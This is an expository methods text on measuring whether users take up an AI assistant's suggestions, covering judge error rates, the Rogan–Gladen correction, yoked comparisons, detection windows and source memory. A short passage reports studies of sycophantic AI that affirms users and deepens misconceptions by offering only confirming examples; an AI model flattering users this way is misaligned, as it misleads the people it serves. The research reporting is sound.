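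Not every study finds that wording matters. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) asked judges to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. When a language model paraphrased the reasoning at that step in 285 records, GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, and both changes could easily be chance. But the judges were looking for a mistake in a chain of reasoning, not deciding whether two texts say the same thing. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) comes closer to that task because its judges compared summaries of the same text. It describes judges as more robust to paraphrase than word-overlap measures, but finds that their biases change with overlap. For example, judges preferred their own summaries more strongly when those summaries shared fewer phrases with human-written ones. So a judge that does well when users repeat the assistant's wording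 may do worse when they use their own.

### Testing a judge against people

Researchers can only learn how often a judge is wrong about uptake by comparing its labels with careful human ones. Two people label a sample of suggestions without seeing the judge's labels, then settle their disagreements. The researcher then calculates *sensitivity*, the share of real uptake that the judge marks, and *specificity*, the share of suggestions without uptake that it leaves unmarked. The sample should exclude conversations used to write the judge's instructions.

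*Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to label medical consultations, including whether a doctor's reply echoed the patient's words and whether each answer was taken up in the next turn. Two people also labelled ten conversations in each of three languages. Cohen's kappa was between 0.68 and 0.72 for the two people, and between 0.80 and 0.85 for GPT-5.1 and the average of their labels. This is encouraging, but each kappa covers many kinds of label, including tone and vocabulary, so GPT-5.1 could be poor at recognising uptake without lowering the figure much.

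Because uptake is rare, researchers often check a larger share of the suggestions that the judge marked as taken up than of the rest. This is efficient, but it can make the judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge marks 120 of 1,000 suggestions as taken up. People check 100 of those and find 62 real cases, then check 100 of the other 880 and find 2. The judge seems to have caught 62 of 64 real cases, or 97%. But the second sample represents far more suggestions than the first. Scaling each sample to its full group gives about 74 real cases among the 120 and about 18 among the 880, so the judge caught 74 of 92, or roughly 80%. Its specificity is about 95%, since it wrongly marked about 46 of the 908 suggestions that users did not take up.

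The estimate of 18 missed cases is based on only two observed cases, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 60. It would be worth checking many more of the suggestions that the judge left unmarked.

The test should also include enough hard cases to report separately: paraphrases with no shared words, messages that share words but are unrelated to the advice, and refusals. Because refusals are uncommon, a judge could accept half of them and still have an overall specificity of 95%.

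Checking one model with another is no substitute for human labels, because both can make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 cases where one automated judge was confident and wrong. In 73 of them, the median score of three language models was the same wrong answer.

The judge's instructions need testing too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges' labels were not very consistent across instructions that human annotators considered largely equivalent. Some of this inconsistency could be randomness, since a model may answer differently when asked the same thing twice. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore tested both repeated and reworded prompts, with 25 judges and four tasks. Rewording reduced agreement more than repetition did in almost every case. A study of uptake should therefore settle on its instructions before measuring the judge's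 errors, and measure those errors again if anyone edits the wording or the provider updates the model.

### Correcting the rate

Once the error rates are known, a researcher can correct the uptake rate that a judge reports. Let θ be the true rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The judge marks a share q₁ of the real cases and wrongly marks a share 1 − q₀ of the rest, so on average it reports a rate of

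p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for model judges.

A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would report a rate of 5% even if nobody had taken up a suggestion. With this judge, a reported rate of 12% implies a true rate of (0.12 − 0.05)/0.75, or about 9.3%, and a reported rate of 6% implies 0.01/0.75, or about 1.3%. If two assistants had these reported rates, the first would appear to have twice the uptake of the second but would actually have seven times as much. A reported rate below 5% gives a negative estimate, which means the specificity estimate is too low or the sample happened to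 contain few false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an uncorrected rate is too high on average when the true rate is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), and too low when it is above. For this judge, that threshold is 20%. The true rate of uptake for a single suggestion will often be lower, and the uncorrected rate will then be too high on average.

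The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates, especially specificity when uptake is rare. If the specificity in the 12% example were 93% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 6.8%, and if it were 97%, the corrected rate would be 11.7%. Lee and colleagues provide a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. If the 12% comes from 1,000 suggestions, and the error rates come from a separate sample of 100 suggestions that users took up and 100 that they didn't, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 2% to 15%. Labelling 1,000 suggestions without uptake instead of 100 would narrow it to about 6% to 13%. Suggestions without uptake are easy to find because they will make up most of a random sample.

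*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) looks at when the correction fails. The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that does no better than guessing, and 0.75 in the example above. When J is small, dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the other figures. Fiedler recommends reporting J and treating all estimates with more caution when it is low, rather than looking for a cleverer formula.

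It is also risky to correct one assistant's rate using a judge's errors measured on another. Fiedler had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions, and one judge's J was 0.18 for the first model and 0.53 for the second. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Something similar could happen with uptake if one assistant gives specific advice and another gives vague advice that almost any later message seems to match.

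The correction adjusts the overall rate but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. In the earlier example, about 46 of the 120 suggestions that the judge marked as taken up were false alarms, and someone would have to read the conversations to find them. The error rates also need to be measured on the same unit as the reported rate. If the judge has a specificity of 95% when it compares a suggestion with a single later message, its specificity will be much lower when it compares the suggestion with every message in a long conversation, because each comparison is another chance of a false match.

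## Ruling out resemblance that comes from a shared subject

A user's text can resemble a suggestion just because both are about the same subject, and even texts on unrelated subjects share some words. In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) replaced one side's turns in recorded British conversations with turns picked at random from other conversations. In one example, a speaker says, "it looks a good vehicle yeah". The real reply, "it does very handy", has a word-similarity score of 0.14, while the random one, "oh we must try it it was so good grilled", scores 0.20.

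A baseline like this can reverse a conclusion. Once Healey and colleagues allowed for shared words, people in the real conversations repeated each other's sentence structures in their next turn less often than happened in the random pairings. Without that comparison, their frequent repetition would look like imitation.

### Subtracting another user's conversation

In a *yoked comparison*, the researcher pairs each user with someone who discussed the same subject with the same assistant. The researcher scores the user's later text against the messages the user received, scores it again against the messages the other person received, and subtracts:

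Δᵢ = m(aᵢ, sᵢ) − m(aᵢ, sⱼ)

Here aᵢ is what user i wrote, sᵢ is what the assistant wrote to that user, sⱼ is what it wrote to the paired user j, and m is any resemblance score, such as word overlap or the cosine similarity of two embeddings.

Suppose the overworked user later writes, "I'll show my manager a one-page list of tasks and ask which can wait". The sentence has seven content words: show, manager, one-page, list, tasks, ask and wait. The user's assistant had suggested "Write a one-page list of your current tasks and show it to your manager". Another overworked user had received the suggestion "Ask your manager which tasks matter most".

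| Compared with | Shared content words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own assistant | show, manager, one-page, list, tasks | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| The other user's assistant | ask, manager, tasks | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Difference | | 2/7 = 0.29 |

"Manager" and "tasks" cancel out because they appear in both suggestions. The result for a single user depends heavily on the pairing, since the other assistant could easily have suggested a list too. Researchers therefore average Δ over many users and test whether the average is above zero. Pairing each user with several others also helps.

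The pairs need to match closely on subject. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) compared the function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, in users' messages with those in replies from their own ChatGPT conversation and from random conversations on any subject. In conversations about coding, users were 0.055 more similar to their own assistant than to a random one, compared with 0.018 in a mixed group that included translation, brainstorming and role-play. Chen and colleagues attribute the high figure for coding to the subject. Comparing coding users' messages with replies from other coding conversations would presumably have made that figure much smaller.

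Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used much closer matches in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They studied a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other has to find it. For comparison, they re-paired descriptions of the same shape from different games, at a similar stage of play. Among people, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used, but the re-paired turns rarely did. When two copies of GPT-5 played, an average of 97.9% of turns contained a shared expression, compared with 98.2% of re-paired turns. Any two copies would have used much the same words, so the overlap doesn't show that partners had agreed on names for the shapes. Their turns were also about eight times as long as people's, which made some overlap almost inevitable. Because both scores were so close to the maximum, the comparison could detect little that was specific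 to a partner.

### An experiment with three dilemmas

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) used a yoked comparison to test whether people reuse what an assistant has just told them. They randomly assigned 200 US adults to four groups of 50. In each of three phases, participants read a real Reddit post asking for advice, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. The posts, shown in varying order, were about a better-paid job in another city, a teenager whose stepfather wants him to study law, and a 23-year-old planning to leave a family that relies on their help.

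Only the second phase involved AI. Before writing, three groups discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the fourth read a fixed AI-written text that restated the dilemma's considerations. The assistants had instructions to help participants reason without recommending anything, so the experiment measures whether people reused considerations and wording, not whether they followed advice. Participants couldn't paste or drag text into the editor, so they had to type anything they reused.

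The researchers compared each participant's advice with the assistant's messages in that participant's conversation and with its messages in another participant's conversation about the same dilemma. The table gives the average differences.

| Own minus yoked | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content words | +0.065 | +0.068 | +0.052 |
| Meaning | +0.031 | +0.030 | +0.023 |
| Meaning, with shared content removed | +0.099 | +0.095 | +0.066 |

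The differences in content words and meaning were statistically significant for all three assistants. In advice with 40 different content words, a difference of 0.065 amounts to two or three extra words. The longest run that participants shared with their assistant averaged about one and a half content words, so they weren't copying whole sentences.

The differences in content words were 0.41 to 0.50 standard deviations above zero. If individual results followed a normal distribution, about a third of participants shared more words with the stranger's conversation than with their own. A yoked comparison can therefore show that a group reused something, but it is poor evidence that any one person did.

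The dilemma affected the advice far more than the assistant did. Rahman and colleagues placed all 200 texts from the second phase on a two-dimensional map, with texts of similar meaning close together. The dilemma explained 81% of the variation in position, and the participant's group explained 0.6%. If the researchers had paired people across dilemmas, almost any advice would have looked like uptake.

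Resemblance from a shared subject is a problem for the experiment's positive control, a check that the method gives a clear result where it should. In the fixed-text group, everyone with the same dilemma read the same text, so the usual yoked comparison would have given exactly zero. The researchers instead compared participants' advice with the text they had read and with a text about a dilemma they had not yet seen, and found a difference of +0.134. The score can evidently detect a difference this large. But participants who had skipped the AI's text would probably have scored above zero too, because they would still have been writing about the same dilemma. The +0.134 therefore doesn't mean that people took twice as much from reading as from conversation.

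The last row of the table comes from a stricter test. The assistants told everyone much the same things: replies from the same assistant about the same dilemma had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for participants' own messages. To remove this common content, the researchers took the embedding s of one participant's conversation and the average direction c of other participants' conversations, both scaled to length 1, and calculated

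u = s − (s · c)c

They then rescaled u to length 1 and repeated the yoked comparison with it. The differences are larger than before, mostly because of the rescaling. With replies this similar, s and c would have a cosine of about 0.94, which leaves a remainder of length 0.34. Rescaling this remainder to length 1 nearly triples any difference, so 0.031 becomes about 0.09.

The conversations also affected participants' answers about their values. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, answers given immediately afterwards had moved away from social interests and towards personal ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the fixed-text group. After the next task, which involved no AI, the difference between the groups was between −0.06 and +0.08. How much participants reused from the conversation didn't predict how far their values moved, so the resemblance score would have been a poor way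 to identify whose values had changed. Some of the change may have come from extra time spent thinking, since the conversations took a few minutes longer than reading the fixed text.

### Advice that everyone receives

A yoked comparison can hide real uptake. If an assistant tells every overworked user to write a one-page list, the suggestion also appears in the paired conversation, so the difference is zero even if every user writes one. The replies in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were so alike that the subtraction may have removed much of what participants took from them. The subtraction leaves only the reuse of content specific to one conversation. To measure uptake of standard advice, a researcher needs to compare users who received it with users who never did.

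### The user's own idea coming back

The content specific to one conversation may not have come from the assistant. In the dilemma experiment, every chat began with the same fixed message. Two conversations with the same assistant about the same dilemma then differed because participants typed different things and, to some extent, because the replies varied at random. Someone who typed "Could they try the new job for six months?" would probably get a reply about a six-month trial. If that person then recommended a trial, the advice would match their own assistant's messages but not those from a stranger's conversation, and the comparison would count the participant's idea as the assistant's. Removing the content that the conversations share doesn't help, because the participant's idea remains.

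Assistants repeat their users a great deal. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more often a speaker uses a common noun when the other speaker has just used it:

P(reply contains the noun | previous message contained it) − P(reply contains the noun)

In English conversations with ChatGPT, the average was 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for its users. The users' average was close to the figures for two collections of human conversations, which ranged from 0.103 to 0.132. ChatGPT also repeated more than its users did in the seven other languages that Blevins tested. Length may explain part of the gap, because a long reply has more room for a repeated noun. The conversations involved only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that other language models also adapt to the other speaker's style, often at least as much as people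 do.

Chen and colleagues point out that a user's message can resemble the assistant's previous reply because the assistant has already adapted to the user. This adaptation appears in ChatGPT's first reply, which was 0.171 more similar in style to its own user's message than to a random user's. The gap averaged 0.068 over the next ten replies. An assistant may therefore already be repeating the user when it makes its first suggestion.

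### Comparing with what the user wrote first

One remedy is to collect a text from the user on the same subject before they see any AI output. The researcher scores both texts against the assistant's messages and subtracts the earlier score from the later one. If the user had already proposed a six-month trial, both texts contain the idea and it cancels out. Rahman and colleagues couldn't use their participants' first texts this way because those were about a different dilemma.

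An experiment in *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing text free of the assistant's influence. One group, writing an essay about the four-day working week, had to state a position and a supporting claim before the assistant would write any text for them. However, they could chat from the start with a version of the assistant designed to guide their thinking, so even their opening sentences may contain its ideas. For a clean comparison, users would need to write something before they had access to any part of the assistant.

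The earlier text may also contain AI ideas from another conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, so its cases are far from typical. One user asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted the message into several other conversations and kept revising it. Anyone who saw only a later conversation would probably have taken the chatbot's text for the user's own.

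Subtracting the earlier text also discards cases where the assistant persuaded users to act on their own idea. Suppose the overworked user had written, "I could make her a list, but it would look like whining", and the assistant had replied that a list was an excellent idea. The user mentions the list both before and after the reply, so the difference is close to zero, even if the user would never have made one without the encouragement.

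Encouragement of this kind can affect what people believe and intend to do. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a model that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. People who received affirmation were less inclined to repair the relationship. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how an assistant can make even a rational person more certain of a misconception by supplying only examples that fit it. In both cases, the belief or action was the user's own, so a measure that subtracts earlier content would miss most of the effect.

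### Counting only new content

A researcher can instead delete everything the user had already written and look for matches in what is left. *Comparison of Lexical Alignment with a Teachable Robot* (2022) uses a similar rule, crediting each shared expression to the speaker who used it first.

In the worked example, suppose the user had asked, "Should I make a list of my tasks?" before the assistant suggested one. Deleting "list" and "tasks" leaves five content words in the later message. Three of them (show, manager and one-page) match the reply from the user's own assistant and two (ask and manager) match the reply from the other user's assistant, so the difference falls from 0.29 to 0.20. The idea of a list no longer counts, but the advice to keep it to one page and show it to the manager still does.

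This rule wrongly discards "list" if the user had only mentioned a list of birthday presents. It also wrongly counts "list" as new if the user had written "maybe I should get it all down on paper". A model judge that checks whether the user had already voiced the suggestion should handle both cases better, though it would still miss ideas that the user had thought of but not yet typed. Crediting whoever used an expression first favours the assistant because it writes much more. In Chen and colleagues' data, the median user message was 18 tokens (words or parts of words) and the median reply was 271, so the assistant will often be first to use a word that the user was about to type.

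*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) offers a graded alternative. It defines the human contribution to an AI's output y as

φ = I(x, y) / I(y)

where x is what the person typed, I(y) is how surprising the output is to the model on its own, and I(x, y) is how much less surprising it becomes once the model has read x. If a reply has a surprisal of 200 bits alone and 120 bits given the user's message, φ is 80/200, or 0.4. A researcher could give less weight to matches with replies that have a high φ. But a reply can be predictable because it is the obvious answer to a question, not because it repeats the user. If someone asks what to put on a swollen ankle, "ice" is highly predictable, and this weighting would discount it even though the user hadn't thought of it.

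### Testing both directions

Chen and colleagues tested whether users' messages resembled the assistant's previous reply and whether the assistant's replies resembled the user's previous message. Over turns 1 to 10, the difference from a random conversation was 0.037 for users and 0.068 for the assistant. The assistant's figure stayed level, while the users' figure rose by about 0.004 per turn. Since the assistant wasn't adapting any further, this rise probably came from the users. But the rise was limited to words like "I" and "you", so it is evidence of a change in style rather than of users acting on suggestions.

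Subtracting one direction from the other would be a mistake, because an assistant can repeat its user constantly and still make suggestions that the user takes up. With Blevins's figures for nouns, the result would be 0.141 − 0.442 = −0.301, which could be misread as showing that users took nothing from ChatGPT. Some ideas also come from both the user and the assistant. If the user proposes talking to the manager, the assistant proposes putting it in writing and the user decides on a one-page list, it would be wrong to credit either of them with the whole plan.

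Another check uses an earlier message from the same conversation as the baseline. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, compared lines of dialogue with the other speaker's preceding line and with an earlier line by that speaker. The similarity was always lower for the earlier line, so the subject of the conversation couldn't explain all of the similarity to the preceding one. To test a suggestion, the researcher would score the user's later text against the reply that contains it and against a previous reply, since both replies share the subject and many of the user's ideas. This method misses suggestions that the assistant had already made in the previous reply, and it still counts ideas that the user raised between the two replies.

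A researcher who can rerun the assistant could give it the same conversation up to the suggestion and generate a reply that the user never saw. The unseen reply should repeat the user's ideas about as much as the real one did, so subtracting its resemblance score from the real reply's score would remove most of the resemblance due to that repetition. The subtraction would also remove resemblance due to advice that the assistant gives every time.

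## Following a suggestion through delay and changes of topic

The overworked user mentioned the sheet fourteen turns after the assistant suggested a list. A researcher who stopped looking after ten turns would have recorded the suggestion as ignored. The result can therefore depend on the length of the *detection window*, the stretch of later turns or time in which a researcher looks for uptake.

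### How long to look

A short tracking window misses users who don't have an occasion to use the advice until later, while a long one allows more coincidental matches. If a detector wrongly matches 1% of a user's later messages to a suggestion, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in n messages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Turns searched | Chance of at least one false match |
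|---|---|
| 3 | 3% |
| 14 | 13% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 200 | 87% |

To keep the chance of at least one false match over 50 turns at 5%, the detector could wrongly match only about one message in a thousand if errors were independent. In practice errors tend to cluster, since a user who mentions the manager once will probably do so again in the next few messages. Clustering lowers the chance by an amount that is hard to guess, so it is safer to measure the chance by searching the same number of turns from users who discussed the same subject but never received the suggestion. If 52% of recipients have a match within 50 turns and 40% of the comparison users do, only the extra 12 percentage points are evidence of uptake.

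The right window length also depends on what the user might adopt. The change in values that Rahman and colleagues measured had faded by the next task, whereas a habit could persist even when the tool is down. Users often have to wait for a chance to act on practical advice, so a window for the task list should last at least until the user next sees the manager.

The three-utterance window in *DeliChess* suited a study of how people respond to each other, in discussions that averaged only about 24 utterances per chess puzzle. The dataset also offers a better way to tell whether players acted on a suggested move, because each player chose a move alone before the discussion and again afterwards. In 487 cases, a player had initially disagreed with the most active speaker in the group. The odds of switching to that speaker's answer were 3.8 times as high when it was the best of the five options,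 while the speaker's share of the talk made no clear difference. Comparing a player's two choices detects a switch no matter how much earlier the argument for it came, though some players may have switched because they thought again.

### Learners of German with two partners

Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026), in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, compared uptake within short windows with uptake across a whole conversation. Uptake here means reusing the partner's words and grammar, since nobody was giving advice. They recorded 78 students of German at four universities in Belgium and the US playing spot-the-difference. Each student played once with a classmate and once with a voice assistant built on an OpenAI model, and spent time before each conversation describing the picture on their own.

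A word counted as taken up if the partner said it first, the student hadn't used it in the opening monologue, and no earlier source had received credit for it. Only the student's first use counted, so someone who said "Teppich" (carpet) ten times scored once. The monologue serves as a baseline, like the text users write before they see any AI output.

Giving all the credit to the first source can understate the influence of later ones. Students took up an average of 11.2 words from the AI when they talked to it first and 4.6 when they talked to it second. For a classmate, the averages were 8.6 and 2.6. By the second conversation, students had already used many of the words that the pictures called for. If a colleague recommends a task list on Monday and the assistant recommends one on Tuesday, the assistant gets no credit under this rule, even if the colleague's advice had no effect.

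The researchers set no limit on how much later a student could take up a new word. The AI introduced an average of 79.6 new words and the classmates 36.4, and students took up 9.3% of the AI's words and 16.2% of their classmates'. After the researchers adjusted for how much each side said, the difference in uptake could be due to chance (p = .062, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one).

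For grammar, Scheinberg and colleagues counted phrases such as "mit dem Hund" (with the dog), in which the preposition determines the form of the article. They tried four limits on how far back the partner could have used the phrase. The adjusted difference accounts for how many different phrases the partner and the student produced.

| Where the partner's phrase could be | Taken up from AI | Taken up from classmate | Adjusted difference | p |
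|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere earlier in the conversation | 7.3 | 5.4 | 1.55 | .090 |
| Partner's last 3 turns | 6.3 | 2.9 | 3.18 | <.001 |
| Last 15 seconds of partner's speech | 5.7 | 2.7 | 3.04 | <.001 |
| Partner's last 15 phrases | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.84 | .001 |

The AI had a clear advantage in all three short windows but not over the whole conversation. Subtracting the last row from the first gives the number of older phrases students took up, which was about the same for each partner (2.1 from the AI and 2.2 from the classmate). Including these phrases therefore added variation without adding to the difference. The p-values exaggerate this contrast, because the estimates of 1.55 and 2.84 each have a standard error of about 0.9.

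The three-turn window also favoured the AI. Students took about 22 turns in a conversation with the AI and 67 with a classmate, so three of the AI's long turns covered far more of the conversation. With windows of 15 phrases, which hold equal amounts of language, the unadjusted gap shrinks from 3.4 to 2.0. Counting turns will cause the same problem in any comparison of a talkative assistant with a terse one.

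Scheinberg and colleagues caution that they can't fully separate reuse of the partner's language from what the shared task would have prompted anyway. A student describing a haunted house needs the word for "ghost" whatever the partner says. They note that researchers would have to vary the partner's language to establish the cause. A short window doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse, since two people looking at the same corner of a room will name the same things within seconds. The grammar count was more vulnerable to this problem than the word count because it didn't use the monologue as a baseline.

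### When the topic changes

The overworked user talked about a spreadsheet formula and a birthday present before returning to the subject of work. A researcher can follow a suggestion through such changes by dividing the conversation into topics and then linking each return to the earlier discussion. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) traces the first step to a 1997 method by Marti Hearst, which detected topic boundaries from lexical cohesion, the extent to which neighbouring passages share vocabulary. Researchers now often use a language model for this step.

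Two systems that organise an AI assistant's memory divide conversations by topic in different ways. In *MemORAI* (2026), the model receives the whole conversation as a numbered list and groups successive messages on the same topic. In *MemSIF* (2026), the model classifies each message as continuing the current topic or not, using a few of the following turns as context. Those turns help when a message is ambiguous. For example, if a user has mentioned both a manager and a friend's birthday, "I'm seeing her tomorrow" could be about either person.

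Either method would put the message about the sheet in a new segment, because other topics came in between. *APO-DD* (2026), a method for untangling chat rooms where several conversations run at once, includes instructions that are useful for the second step. The paper warns against superficial keyword matching, which might link the user's "sheet" to the spreadsheet. It also describes the common error of linking a follow-up question to where the subject first came up, when the question responds to an alternative that someone suggested later. Similarly, the message about the sheet belongs with the reply that proposed a list, not with the user's first complaint about work.

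People should check a sample of these links. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) found acceptable agreement between language models and human coders overall, but changes of topic were among the most error-prone cases. Speakers rarely announce them, and even the human coders found them ambiguous. Models also tended to miss the connection when a student resumed a thought after someone else briefly interjected, so a gap of fourteen turns is presumably harder to track.

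Searching only the turns that return to the suggestion's topic reduces the reading, but it may not reduce the chance of a false match, because false matches are most likely when the subject is the same. If 10 of 200 later turns are about work and false matches are spread evenly at 1% per turn, the narrower search cuts the chance of at least one from 87% to 10%. But a rate of 1% over 200 turns means two false matches on average. If both fall in the 10 turns about work, the rate in those turns is 20%, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The comparison users' turns need the same restriction.

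A narrow search can also miss cases where the user acts on a suggestion while seeming to discuss something else. The spreadsheet formula might have been for the task list, in which case the user was following the advice one turn after receiving it.

While following the topic, the coder should record any other source that could have given the user the idea, such as a sister's advice that the user mentions while discussing the birthday present.

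| Turns after the suggestion | Topic | What the coder records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Workload | The assistant suggests a one-page task list for the manager |
| 1–7 | Spreadsheet formula | Nothing |
| 8–13 | Birthday present | Rival source at turn 11: "My sister says to write everything down before I talk to her" |
| 14 | Workload again | Stated plan: "I'm bringing her a sheet with everything on my plate" |

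The sister's advice is more recent and covers writing things down, but not giving the manager anything to read, which so far only the assistant has proposed. Details like this can help separate two sources, provided the coder noted them before seeing what the user did. If the assistant repeats its suggestion, the coder should record a second exposure, because an action logged as "fourteen turns later" might come only three turns after a reminder. The log will still omit any source the user doesn't mention.

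### Users who leave

Many users close a chat soon after getting an answer, and the log can't show what they did next. Statisticians call such records *censored*. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) explains that censoring means the exact time of an event is unknown, typically because someone withdrew from a study or the study ended first. Counting everyone who left as having ignored the suggestion underestimates uptake. Dropping them overestimates it, because that removes people who left early but keeps those who took up the suggestion early.

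The usual remedy is the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which uses each person's record for as long as it lasts. The estimated share of users who have not yet taken up the suggestion by time t is

Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where the product covers every interval up to t, nᵢ is the number of users still present without uptake at the start of an interval, and dᵢ is the number who take up the suggestion during it. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) used this formula with conversation turns as the unit of time, to estimate how long AI models went before their first unsafe reply. Here it is for 100 invented users who received the suggestion about the list.

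| Turns after the suggestion | Present, no uptake yet | Took it up | Left without uptake | Estimated uptake so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 100 | 6 | 24 | 6% |
| 6–10 | 70 | 7 | 23 | 15% |
| 11–20 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 24% |
| 21–50 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 31% |

In the second row, 7 of the 70 remaining users took up the suggestion, so the share without uptake falls from 0.94 to 0.94 × 0.90, or about 0.85. By turn 50, estimated uptake is 31%. Counting everyone who left as not taking up the suggestion would give 19% (19 of 100), and excluding them would give 51% (19 of 37). The 31% estimate is imprecise because the last row is based on only 20 people.

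The estimate assumes that users who left were as likely to take up the suggestion later as those who stayed, which is doubtful in a chat. Someone may leave because the advice was useless, or because it was so useful that they went off to write the list. If none of the 63 who left ever used it, true uptake was 19%, and if all of them did, it was 82%. The log can't narrow this range, but if the researcher can link conversations from the same account, a user who returns the next day is no longer lost.

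False matches also accumulate in such a table. At 1% per turn, they alone would bring estimated uptake to about 40% by turn 50, more than the 31% here. The estimate therefore needs to be compared with one for users who never received the suggestion.

To find out what makes uptake more likely, a researcher can model the *hazard*, h, which is the chance of uptake at a given turn for a user who hasn't shown any before. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) did this for the step at which AI agents first chose to end a task, with censoring at step 20. The model is a logistic regression with one row of data for each agent at each step:

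log(h/(1 − h)) = αₜ + Xβ

The term αₜ lets the hazard vary from step to step, and X describes the conditions. For suggestions, X could include how specific the advice was, whether the current turn had returned to the advice's topic, and whether a competing source had appeared.

### Whose idea was it?

When the log leaves the source of an idea in doubt, asking the user may not settle it, because people often remember an idea but forget where they got it. Psychologists call the result *cryptomnesia*, or unconscious plagiarism. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experiment on it in 1989, which Adam Grant describes in an article excerpted on SMU's *Wall Street Journal* page. People in groups of four took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals, each giving four ideas per category. When they later tried to write down their own ideas, 75% included at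 least one of somebody else's. When they tried to think of new ones, 71% repeated another member's idea and only 8% repeated their own.

The 75% figure is high partly because each person wrote down 16 ideas. An error rate of 8% per idea would be enough for about 74% of people to make at least one mistake. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, also point out that Brown and Murphy required participants to fill in every answer, so some may have written down ideas that they suspected weren't theirs. However, participants in *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), who took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in a puzzle, plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants.

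People are especially likely to claim an idea that they have worked on. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had groups of students think of unusual uses for objects such as a brick. The students then improved some of the group's ideas, imagined others and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they wrongly recalled an average of 0.26 untouched ideas as their own, compared with about 1.4 improved ones, out of an equal number of each. In a second experiment, with ideas for improving student life, the averages were 0.62 and 1.6. Each experiment had fewer than 30 participants, but Perfect and Stark had found the same pattern in several earlier studies. They suggest that improving an idea feels much like inventing one, so people later confuse the two. A user who turns the written list into a phone call has done this kind of work on the assistant's suggestion. Adapted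 uptake may therefore be the hardest kind for users to report, as well as the hardest for software to detect.

People also mistake their own ideas for someone else's. Hollins and colleagues had pairs of people take turns producing ideas, then asked some of them to recall their partner's. These people often listed their own ideas instead, more often than other participants claimed a partner's ideas as their own, and both errors became more common after a delay. Users answering a survey could therefore credit an assistant with ideas they had thought of themselves.

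*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people remember where ideas came from after working with a chatbot. In the first session, 184 people produced 40 short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each. They had a chatbot's help with half the ideas and half the sentences, in every combination. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and judged whether each idea was their own. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and confidence is on a scale from 0 to 100.

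| Source of the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Participant | Participant with chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Participant with chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 |

The second row most closely matches a user who puts an assistant's suggestion in their own words. Participants did worse than chance there, crediting themselves with roughly six in ten of the chatbot's ideas. They seem to have judged whose idea it was partly by who wrote the sentence, because they also credited the chatbot with about a third of their own ideas when it had helped with the wording. The 92.4% in the first row therefore doesn't prove that they remembered their own ideas well. Someone who assumed that every sentence in their own style contained their own idea would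 have scored 100% in the first row and zero in the second.

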